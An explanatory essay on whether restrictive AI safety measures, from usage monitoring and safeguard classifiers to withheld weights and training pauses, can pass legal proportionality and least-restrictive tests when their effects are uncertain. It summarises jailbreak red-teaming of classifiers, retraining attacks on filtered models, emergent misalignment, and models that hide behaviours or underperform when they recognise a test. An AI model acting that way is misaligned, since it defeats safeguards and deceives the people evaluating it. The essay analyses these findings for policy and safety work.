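# Justifying restrictive safety measures on AI models when their effects are uncertain

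## What is a restrictive safety measure, and what does the least-restrictive test ask of it?

A restrictive safety measure reduces the risk from an AI model by limiting what the model can do, who may use it, or whether its developer trains or offers it at all. These measures range from mild ones, such as logging users' requests, to severe ones, such as removing a finished model from the market. Governments impose some of them, and developers adopt others voluntarily. All of them burden someone, and both law and everyday ethics hold that a restriction should limit people no more than its purpose requires. Lawyers have turned this rule into the least-restrictive test, under which a restriction fails if a less burdensome one would have been as effective.

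Applying the least-restrictive test requires knowing what the restriction will do and what the milder alternatives would have done, but with AI models people often know neither.

### Learned systems

Programmers write ordinary software as rules. A payroll program deducts tax at a certain rate because somebody typed that rate into it, and an auditor can find that line in the code. A learned system has no such line because its behaviour comes from training on data. The learned systems that matter here are mostly large AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their developers start with a network of simple calculations governed by billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. They feed it text, compare its output with what they wanted, and use a procedure that adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of rounds, the network produces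 fluent prose or working code. Nobody chose the individual weights, and nobody can say what most of them contribute.

An engineer who knows a model's design still knows little about its behaviour. Two models can have the same layers, connected in the same way and trained towards the same objective, while only one of them can find an exploitable flaw in a web browser. The difference lies in the weights, where researchers can trace some behaviours but cannot yet read off a full list of abilities. Developers therefore set tasks and count successes, which gives them only a sample of what the model can do with particular instructions and tools. Someone else with a better instruction, or with money for further training, may get more out of the same weights. Safety measures are also hard to assess, because developers who train a model not to help with computer break-ins can only sample how well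 the training worked.

### The measures, from light to tight

Usage monitoring does not change the model. The developer logs requests, searches the logs for signs of misuse and closes the accounts involved. In February 2024, OpenAI shut accounts that it and Microsoft had linked to state-backed hacking groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. However, monitoring often catches people only after the model has answered some of their requests.

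A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests and answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 with classifiers aimed at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

A monitor or classifier leaves a model's dangerous ability in place, so anyone who gets past it can use that ability. Some developers try to remove the ability itself. They can train the ability out by continuing to train a finished model until it does badly at the task or produces only refusals. Or they can filter the training data to remove the texts from which the model would have learned the ability. Either method can produce models with reduced offensive cyber capability, which the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have released, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian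 news report on Chinese AI policy. In 2025, researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute used filtering to train models from scratch on data without texts on dangerous biology.

Vetted access limits who can use a model rather than the model itself. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government would let it offer Mythos 5, its strongest cybersecurity model, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI called its arrangement a temporary step and said government approval of customers should not become the long-term default.

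A developer can also withhold a model altogether, or withhold its weights while still selling access over the internet. OpenAI held back the full version of its early language model GPT-2 from February to November 2019. The choice matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights, run them on a private machine and retrain them. The developer cannot apply its monitors and classifiers to these copies, and nobody can recall them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes a risk-management framework that DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory known for publishing its weights, adopted in late 2026. The framework sets conditions for publishing weights and covers cybercrime, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Actualno reports that if a model is at or beyond the frontier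 in one of these areas, DeepSeek may end open-weight release unless an internal analysis documents a margin of safety. The company concedes that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still at an early stage.

Withdrawal takes away a model that people already use. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them.

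A pause in training is even more restrictive, because it keeps a model from being created, at least for a time. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on.

This order from least to most restrictive is rough. A defender whom the government leaves off an approved list may lose more than a casual user loses when a model becomes unavailable. It is an open question whether any exact order exists while the measures' effects are uncertain.

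### Who bears the burden

A measure's burden is the legitimate use, rights, money or time it takes from those it limits. Who bears this burden and what they lose vary a good deal.

| Measure | Who bears most of the burden | What they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Usage monitoring | All users; the developer | Some privacy; staff and computing costs |
| Safeguard classifiers | Users with harmless requests that look dangerous, above all defenders and biologists; the developer | Answers, time; computing costs |
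| Training a capability out, or filtering the data | Everyone with a lawful use for the ability; the developer | The ability itself; training costs and sometimes quality elsewhere |
| Access for vetted users only | People off the list: small firms, independent researchers, often foreigners | The model, while rivals on the list have it |
| Withholding release | Researchers and firms that would have studied or adapted the model; users in countries without a hosted service | Independent study, local control |
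| Withdrawal | Customers who built on the model; the developer | Working products; revenue |
| Pause in training | The developer and its investors; future users everywhere | Revenue and competitive position; benefits that arrive late |

Security defenders come up so often because attack and defence use the same skills. Someone looking for a flaw to patch sends much the same request as someone looking for a flaw to exploit. When a safeguard such as a classifier blocks the defender's harmless request, engineers call this a false positive. False positives are most common among people whose lawful work is closest to the danger, such as penetration testers, virologists and toxicologists, while a user who wants a recipe or a spreadsheet formula may never encounter one. Training the ability out of the model can burden defenders more, because a developer can exempt a trusted customer from a classifier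 but cannot give that customer an ability the model lacks. Vetted access can instead shift the burden away from defenders. When a group of them got Mythos 5 back in June 2026, the burden fell on everyone outside the group.

Outside researchers who examine a model can find out how dangerous it is and whether a restriction on it works, so a measure that shuts them out also reduces the evidence needed to judge it. Such evidence is already scarce in places. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by Actualno, found published safety-test results for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies.

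People in other countries have the least say over a restriction because they do not vote for the government that imposes it. The restriction may also be based on nationality, as it was in the directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a restriction can affect people it was not aimed at. Anthropic complied with that directive by taking both models offline, so Americans lost access too.

Some philosophers would count the AI system itself among those a restriction can burden. Moret argues in *AI Welfare Risks* that near-future systems may have welfare, and that restricting their behaviour and using reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty) could harm them, which would put concern for them partly at odds with safety. Carl Shulman questions this conflict in an interview reproduced in the forum post *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, arguing that a takeover by AI could be even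 worse for the welfare of AI systems. Nobody has established that any present system has interests, and courts so far count only burdens on people and their organisations.

### The four steps of the proportionality test

Courts in many countries review restrictions of rights using the proportionality test, a sequence of four questions. Prussian administrative courts developed an early form of it in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later brought it into constitutional law. Jackson (2015), in *Constitutional Law in an Age of Proportionality*, describes it as shared by constitutional courts and international tribunals, with the United States as the supposed outlier.

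For example, a 2019 EU regulation requires member states to store two fingerprints on the chip of the identity cards they issue. In CJEU (2024), a case against the city of Wiesbaden, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether this requirement was compatible with the right to respect for private life.

Judges first ask whether the measure has a legitimate aim, meaning one for which the law allows the authorities to limit a right. The fingerprints had two such aims. According to the summary of the ruling published by Avukati, they were meant to help combat false identity cards and identity theft, and to let EU citizens identify themselves reliably when they travel or settle elsewhere in the Union.

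The next requirement is suitability, which means that the measure must contribute to the aim, though it need not solve the whole problem. A forger can print a convincing card, but the holder's fingers will not match somebody else's prints, so the measure can help. The measure would fail this test if, for example, no official had a device that could read the chip.

Judges then apply the least-restrictive test, also called necessity or minimal impairment. Here they had to decide whether the EU could have achieved the same result with a less restrictive measure. The obvious candidate was a card with a facial image and no fingerprints. The Court rejected it because a facial image alone identifies people less effectively, since ageing, lifestyle, illness and surgery can all alter a face.

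The last step is balancing, because even the mildest measure that works may do too much harm for the benefit it brings. Judges therefore weigh the gain in security against the intrusion on millions of cardholders. In this case the Court gave the aims great weight and held that the fingerprint requirement was justified. It still declared the regulation invalid for an unrelated reason, which was that the legislature had relied on the wrong treaty article.

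As Jackson explains, Canadian judges apply the tests in sequence so that they weigh the public interest against the right only when the two really conflict. The government carries the burden of justification, and a measure that is unsuitable or unnecessary fails before judges reach the balancing step. South African judges instead consider the same factors together in one overall assessment.

### The least-restrictive test, precisely

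Much of the test's force lies in the phrase "as effective". Write p(M) for the protection that a measure M gives, meaning the share of the expected harm that it averts, and b(M) for its burden. M fails the least-restrictive test if there is an available alternative A for which

b(A) < b(M) and p(A) ≥ p(M).

An alternative counts against a measure only if it is both less burdensome and at least as protective. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials face 1,000 attempts to pass with a false or borrowed card. A facial image exposes 900 of them, and a facial image with two fingerprints exposes 980. The image alone is less burdensome but exposes fewer attempts, so it does not count against the fingerprints. A critic would have to propose another alternative, perhaps a better hologram, that is less burdensome than the image with fingerprints and exposes at least 980 attempts.

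If the facial image exposes 979 instead, the fingerprints still pass the test, even though taking everybody's prints yields only one extra detection. Objections to that trade-off belong to the balancing step, because the least-restrictive test rules out only burdens that add no protection. This assumes that judges compare alternatives with the protection the chosen measure provides, rather than with a target fixed beforehand. Courts and scholars disagree about which comparison to use.

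The alternative must also be "available", because governments can nearly always imagine a milder measure that would work with unlimited staff or with technology that does not exist yet. An alternative that spares one group by shifting the burden to another is not clearly milder.

In EU law, the demand has a basis in Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union, under which Union action "shall not exceed what is necessary" to achieve the treaties' objectives (quoted by Koen Lenaerts, President of the Court of Justice, in a paper for a European Central Bank symposium; ECB, 2021). The Court stated its own formula in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a case about a ban on hormones in livestock farming. When authorities have several appropriate measures available, they must choose "the least onerous", and the disadvantages must not be disproportionate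 to the aims. The Court usually applies this standard more strictly to member states than to the Union's own legislature, whose acts it tends to strike down only when they are manifestly disproportionate.

EU data-protection law refers to both "less" and "least" intrusive means. A company that processes data for its "legitimate interests" must consider whether there are less intrusive means, while the duty to keep data to a minimum calls for the least intrusive means. Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen discuss this distinction in an essay announced in *New publication by Paul De Hert and Anja Dekhuijzen*, a notice from the Brussels research group LSTS. Under the formula above, the two tests are equivalent, because a measure is the least restrictive of the equally effective options if none of the others is less restrictive. In practice, they can differ in how far the search for alternatives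 must go. A decision-maker can compare a measure with the two or three alternatives that critics have proposed, but can't be sure of having compared it with every possible alternative.

Canadian judges use the term "minimal impairment", which is part of the framework set out in *R. v. Oakes*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision. The government must first show that a law authorises the restriction and that the restriction's purpose is important enough. Judges then examine whether the means are rationally connected to that purpose, whether they impair the right as little as possible, and whether they meet what Jackson calls "proportionality as such", the balancing step.

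The closest US equivalent is "narrow tailoring", along with the search for "less restrictive alternatives". Judges use both in strict scrutiny, the most demanding level of constitutional review, which also requires the government to show a compelling purpose. Strict scrutiny does not normally include a separate balancing step. American judges have balanced interests in other settings, sometimes explicitly accounting for uncertainty. In *Dennis v. United States*, a 1951 free-speech case, the Supreme Court's plurality weighed the gravity of an evil "discounted by its improbability" against the invasion of speech.

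The data-protection rules also bind private companies, but only in how they handle personal data. The other rules described here bind public authorities. When DeepSeek withholds its model weights, no constitutional court reviews whether a classifier would have been enough. A company whose decisions affect millions of people can still use that comparison as an ethical standard, but nobody can enforce it in the same way.

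### Three steps that depend on effects

Judges can decide whether a measure has a legitimate aim by reading the law. Few people would deny that a government may try to prevent attacks on hospitals or power grids. Suitability, the least-restrictive test and balancing, however, all depend on what happens if the measure applies.

A government might allow only approved defenders to use a model that is good at finding software flaws. Judging the suitability of this limit requires knowing whether it will reduce attacks. That depends on whether attackers can get a comparable model elsewhere, perhaps as an open-weight download, and on whether the excluded defenders would have patched flaws that attackers now find first. If attackers can easily get such a model and the excluded defenders would have patched many of those flaws, the limit could increase the harm. The least-restrictive test requires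 estimating how much protection the limit provides and how much each milder option would provide. The milder options are to open the model to everyone with a classifier, with monitoring, or with its ability to find flaws reduced by training. Balancing requires estimating both the harm averted and the value of the patches, studies and products that the limit prevented.

The fingerprint case looked easy because it turned on familiar facts, such as that faces age. Governments lacked such facts in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Some imposed curfews that later evidence showed to be counterproductive in certain countries, so even suitability was in doubt. Several ordered untested general lockdowns without knowing whether milder rules would have worked as well. More than 150 countries fully or partly closed schools while both sides of the balance, the infections prevented and the harm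 to children, were uncertain.

The least-restrictive test is the most vulnerable of the three to uncertainty because it depends on the effects of measures that nobody took. A government that withdraws a model can observe what follows, but not what would have happened if the model had stayed available behind a classifier. No one can then check whether an inequality such as p(A) ≥ p(M) is true, so the result may depend on who has to prove it. The authorities lose if they must show that no milder measure would have been as effective, and the people under the restriction lose if they must show that one would have been.

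Three questions follow. What can justify a tight restriction on an AI model when nobody knows what effects the restriction or its alternatives will have? Does "least restrictive" still mean anything then? And which procedures can replace a comparison of those effects?

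## How well can the effects of a safety measure on an AI model be predicted?

Suppose a developer adds a classifier to a model to block requests about dangerous pathogens. Predicting its effects requires estimating how many dangerous requests it will stop, how much harm those requests would have led to, whether the people making them will get the same help from another model, and whether the classifier will have side effects. Researchers have measured blocking in some detail, but they know much less about the harm, and what help other models provide can change within months.

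### Blocking, false positives and cost

Some of the most detailed figures on safeguard classifiers come from Anthropic researchers testing their own product. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a dangerous field. They wrote rules in ordinary language for which topics to allow and which to forbid. A language model then generated examples of both, and the researchers used these to train one classifier that screens requests and another that scores the answer as the model writes it.

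With the classifiers in place, the model refused over 95 per cent of the jailbreak attempts that the researchers had kept out of the training data, compared with 14 per cent without them. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7 per cent more computation.

The team also invited 405 people to try to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. The researchers estimate that the attackers spent more than 3,000 hours, and nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the attackers faced an earlier prototype, which refused far more requests than the version with the 0.38-point figure. The best evidence that the classifiers resist attack therefore comes from a different version than the best evidence that they add few refusals.

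One submission looked like a complete success at first, but the fault was in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (word fragments) of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. Because of faults like this, a developer can measure a classifier correctly and still misjudge how the whole product behaves.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on a system of the 2025 design. Across 695,000 queries, testers found 13 serious weaknesses. Four of these worked on every target question, and testers reported that each took an average of 27 hours to find. The earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore did not show that the design had none, although the stricter prototype may have been harder to beat.

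The 2026 system reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. A check that uses little computing covers all traffic, and a more intensive one looks only at suspicious cases. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the system silently alongside the live service, it flagged 0.05 per cent of traffic. It used a fortieth of the computing needed by their first version of this design, which had used about 50 per cent more than the 2025 classifiers. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a single attack that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. However, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in an intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

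It is hard to say how much 1,700 hours of failed attacks should reassure anyone, because attackers learn from their attempts. They keep what nearly worked, vary it and share what succeeds, and one discovery can then work for everyone who hears of it. The standard estimate for independent attempts therefore doesn't apply. Under that estimate, n failures would put the true success rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, so 1,000 failures would put it below 0.3 per cent. However, a jailbreak may also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attack methods to a hard science test, accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one and 32.3 per cent with the other.

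The 0.05 per cent figure counts everything the system flagged, including requests that really were dangerous, so it is an upper limit on the rate of false positives. It is also an average over all users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 of a million requests come from virologists and toxicologists, and that 400 of the 500 flags are on those requests. The classifier then stops a fifth of their requests, but only about one in 10,000 of everybody else's. A developer could report the same average if the flags were spread evenly, although the burden on these specialists would then be much smaller.

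### Removing the knowledge instead

Classifiers offer no protection once anyone can download a model's weights, but filtering the training data might. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in the EleutherAI experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They built a list of key terms from about 24,000 biology documents and searched the training data for texts containing at least two of the terms. The stronger filter removed every such text, 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main training phase. The weaker filter ran some of the flagged texts through a small classifier and put back those classified as harmless. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

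The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filter. They tested the models on harmless facts that stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. On questions that did not show the possible answers side by side, the filtered models scored at about chance, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

In a harder test, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps, and the filtering remained substantially effective. Earlier methods, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of them failed even when the researchers retrained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text, so a customer could have removed the safeguard by accident while adapting the model.

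However, a filtered model could still use a passage containing the answer when O'Brien and colleagues supplied one, and combining such passages with retraining defeated every defence they tried. The models were also small, and multiple-choice questions are a crude measure of danger. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the standard version of the test, compared with 25 per cent for blind guessing, so they had to cut many questions that a model could answer from the choices alone. They point out that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on the worst a model could do. It is not yet known whether filtering works as well on a frontier model.

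### Side effects

Training adjusts weights that a model uses for many purposes, so training on a narrow task can change its behavior on others. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some answers said that AI should enslave humans. In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the effect did not appear. The code was the same in both experiments, so an engineer could not have predicted the difference by inspecting the code alone.

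Betley and colleagues trained a model to do something bad, while safety training usually pushes a model towards caution. Their result makes it plausible that a narrow safety measure could have broad effects, but it does not show that those effects would be harmful.

Later work suggests that the spread is partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, with some test questions affected much more than others. They tried different training schedules and found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. But the model's internal activity on the test questions before the narrow training helped predict how it would answer them afterwards. That could help a developer who already knows which questions to worry about.

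O'Brien and colleagues expected that training a model on false biology would strengthen the filter, so they had another model write false versions of the biology documents that had supplied their key terms. But training on these often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous topics. The researchers suspect that the fake texts made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit quirks in the test. If so, the higher scores may not reflect real knowledge. They also discuss work by other groups who filtered toxic text out of training data and sometimes got models that were easier to attack. They tentatively suggest that filtering works better on precise facts, which a model can learn from only a few documents, than on general tendencies.

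Training against a behaviour can also teach a model to hide it, so test scores improve while the behaviour remains. Classifiers, monitoring and access lists avoid all these problems because they don't change the model's weights. Their side effects fall on users instead, some of whom may stop using the model.

### How much harm is there to avert?

Blocking a dangerous request averts harm only if the answer would have helped someone cause it. In biology, test scores suggest that a model's answers would help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on answering open-ended biology questions, writing laboratory protocols and finding out why an experiment failed. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform experts with doctorates at all three.

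A randomised trial gave less clear results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The participants were randomly assigned, 76 to have only the internet and 77 to also have the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial tested what an unrestricted model adds.

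Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the difference means little. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded compared with 55.3 per cent. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

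This trial doesn't show that there is no risk, though opponents of restrictions might cite it as evidence of that. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. Participants had just four hours of training in how to use the models, and developers have since released stronger ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

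The trial also does not prove that there is a risk. The main comparison leaned slightly the other way, and the interval for the pooled estimate includes 1, the value that means no effect. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. If a developer restricts a model because it "cannot rule out" such help, that claim is consistent with the trial, but it would be consistent with almost any trial of this size.

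The figures can be turned into a rough estimate of protection. Let N be the number of people who attempt an attack, s the share who would succeed without AI, r the factor by which AI multiplies that share, and H the harm from each success. Expected harm is then N·s·r·H with an unrestricted model and N·s·H with a restriction that removes all of the AI's help. The share of harm averted is

(N·s·r·H − N·s·H) / (N·s·r·H) = (r − 1) / r.

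With r = 1.42, a perfect restriction averts 30 per cent of the harm. At the top of the interval, 2.62, it averts 62 per cent. At the bottom, 0.74, it increases the harm by 35 per cent, because it keeps attackers from getting bad advice that would have held them back. So even for a restriction that works perfectly, the best available trial is consistent with anything from a clear increase in harm to a reduction of well over half.

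This calculation makes protection easier to estimate by assuming that AI doesn't lead more people to try, that the effect on a typical task carries over to a whole project, and that novices are the people to worry about. N and H cancel out only because protection is expressed as a share. The balancing step of the proportionality test requires the absolute amount of harm, which depends on both N and H, and no laboratory trial can measure either.

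In a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters expected AI to more than double the share of participants who completed the core sequence, from 12 per cent in the internet group to 27 per cent in the AI group. Both predictions were too high.

### Substitutes, and why protection may expire

How long a restriction protects people depends on when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, most likely an open-weight one. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

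Epoch AI, a research institute, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag between the two dates averaged four months, or six months if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one it was catching up with.

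In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models on computer attacks alone. It used 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks, including one with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as a closed model from four months earlier, and on the networks it matched one from almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 to be well behind the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model for cyber work at its release.

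| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 on the stricter reading |
| AISI | Cyber ability, open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber ability, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |

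In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, in a summary listed under its *Open-weight models*. The best open model it covered was GLM-5.3, the successor to the one AISI had tested. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so it is unclear whether the lag had grown since July. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so a lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from early 2026. That was before two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. AISI had warned that its own estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps.

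The lag can nearly disappear on some benchmarks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were both only about two months old. But Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find such flaws, and it scored below both on a test of developing working exploits. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones, so its estimate of a four-month lag may be too short. According to the forum post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap almost twofold, although poor service from the companies that host open models for testers may inflate the gap on private ones.

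A restriction on a single model loses most of its effect once an open equivalent appears, so its benefit depends on the length of this lag. Suppose a restriction averts 60 per cent of the harm until a substitute exists and nothing afterwards, that harm would arrive evenly over time, and that officials care about the next two years. With a lag of four months, the restriction averts 60 × 4/24 = 10 per cent of the harm over the two years, rising to 17.5 per cent with a lag of seven months. A government that restricts every new model can keep attackers a few months behind indefinitely.

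The months gained can matter more than this sum suggests if defenders use them. AISI calls the lag a preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the same tools. Z.ai tried to create a short preparation period by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and giving selected security partners access first. A measure that also takes the model away from defenders leaves them with less to prepare with. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

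A restriction may also push people towards the substitute. Customers without access to a closed model have a reason to run an open one, where no developer can watch for misuse. AISI found the open models' safeguards easy to get around, since a few repeated attempts overcame the occasional refusal. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, helped with exploits and attacks without resistance when AISI and CAISI tested it together. If enough would-be attackers move from a monitored service to an unmonitored copy, the restriction leaves the developer unable to detect people it could previously have caught.

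Substitutes also reduce the burden of a restriction. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Chief executive Clem Delangue argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI finds this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot adapt that quickly. Neither has data that would settle the disagreement. It is fairly clear that a restriction's protection and its burden both shrink as open models catch up, though not necessarily at the same speed.

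### Which of these can anyone measure?

The quantities differ widely in how long it takes to learn them, and some may stay unknown however long anyone waits.

| Quantity | How to find out | When |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordinary requests blocked | Run the classifier silently on live traffic | Days |
| Extra computing cost | Read it off the same run | Days |
| Share of known attacks blocked | Replay them | Days |
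| False positives among biologists or security staff | Identify these users and have experts review the blocked requests | Weeks |
| Side effects that someone thought to test for | Compare the model before and after | Days to weeks |
| Help to novices | Run a randomised trial | Months, by which time newer models exist |
| Time until a substitute appears | Test open models as they come out | Months, and only in hindsight |
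| Attacks nobody has discovered yet | Wait for someone to find them | Perhaps never |
| Side effects nobody thought to test for | Wait for users to run into them | Perhaps never |
| Harm averted | Observe a world without the measure | Perhaps never |

Even long observation cannot show how much catastrophic harm a restriction prevents, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose that a restriction halves the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The probability of a century without any attack would be about 61 per cent with the restriction and 37 per cent without it, so nobody could tell with confidence from such a century whether the restriction had any effect. The effect on frequent, smaller harms such as fraud or routine break-ins is easier to measure, though this would still require a comparable group of people without the restriction.

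The burdens of a safety measure are usually easier to quantify quickly than the protection it provides. A company can count refused requests and lost revenue within a week, but it can't count the attacks that the measure prevented. Critics of a restrictive measure will therefore usually have better figures than its defenders, whichever side is right.

Even the quick measurements assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously, or do worse at a dangerous task than it could, and the developer then learns little about how it behaves with real users. This is less of a problem for counts from live traffic, because the requests are genuine. It is most serious for measures meant to remove an ability, because a model that lacks the ability can get the same score as one that is holding it back. Retraining attacks like those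 in *Deep Ignorance* offer a partial check. If long training on the missing material fails to bring out the ability, the model probably never had it, although a better attack could still show that it did.

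## Can measures be ranked by restrictiveness when their effects are uncertain?

Some constitutional lawyers think judges can't apply the proportionality test at all when facts are missing, because every step after establishing a legitimate aim depends on what the measures do. Judges can still apply the test in ordinary disputes between experts, because courts have standards of proof and can consult their own experts. The difficulty arises when experts say they can't tell what the measures would do, or disagree in a way that nobody can yet resolve.

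Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, scientists did not know whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. If they could, restrictions on the whole population were easy to defend, but if not, isolating the sick might have been enough. Neither possibility seemed more likely, so the outcome of the test depended on which one the judge assumed.

Even on this argument, the test rules out measures that are clearly unsuitable, unnecessary or disproportionate. There may be more of these than the argument implies, because the least-restrictive test requires only a comparison. A judge must know whether an alternative protects at least as well as the chosen measure, but not how much harm either averts. The number of attackers and the damage each could do therefore largely don't matter until the balancing step. The remaining uncertainty is about things that affect some measures more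 than others. For example, whether a new jailbreak works on every question greatly affects how well a classifier protects, but makes no difference if nobody can use the model.

### As protective, or protective enough?

Anyone who compares measures must first decide how much protection a less burdensome alternative has to give. On the same-protection reading, it has to protect at least as well as the chosen measure. On the target reading, it only has to reach a level of protection fixed beforehand, even if the chosen measure protects better.

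Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, defends a strict form of the same-protection reading. As Bilchitz (2014) explains in *Necessity and proportionality*, Barak thinks an alternative may differ from the chosen measure only in limiting the right less. If it also costs the state more, judges should consider it only at the balancing step. Bilchitz objects that this can make the test nearly useless, since a milder measure will rarely work exactly as well. He gives the example of a German ban on sweets made mainly of puffed rice and cocoa powder, which was meant to stop shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate. The Federal Constitutional Court held the ban unnecessary because a label would protect shoppers equally effectively. But some shoppers don't read labels, so the ban would surely have prevented more mistakes, and in practice the judges accepted a label that worked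 well enough.

Canada's Supreme Court has openly accepted this. In a 2009 case brought by a Hutterite religious community, Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote that an alternative need not achieve the government's goal to exactly the same degree, as long as it does so "in a real and substantial manner". This is close to the target reading, except that the judges decide what is substantial during the case, when they already know what each measure can do.

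How a court reads the least-restrictive test can change the step at which it decides a case. In 2004 Israel's Supreme Court reviewed the route of the separation barrier between Israelis and Palestinians. The petitioners proposed routes that would have harmed Palestinian villagers less, but the judges accepted the military's view that these gave less security. The chosen route therefore passed the least-restrictive test, and the judges rejected it only at the later balancing step. Bilchitz argues that it could have failed the least-restrictive test, because another route would have protected Israelis substantially while harming Palestinians much less.

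His own version of the test goes beyond checking measures against a target. When a milder measure protects somewhat less, he would have judges ask whether the gain for rights makes up for the loss of protection. Dieter Grimm, a former judge of the German constitutional court, warns against balancing at this earlier step because it makes the result less predictable. Using a target avoids some of that danger because the weighing happens once, when someone sets the target.

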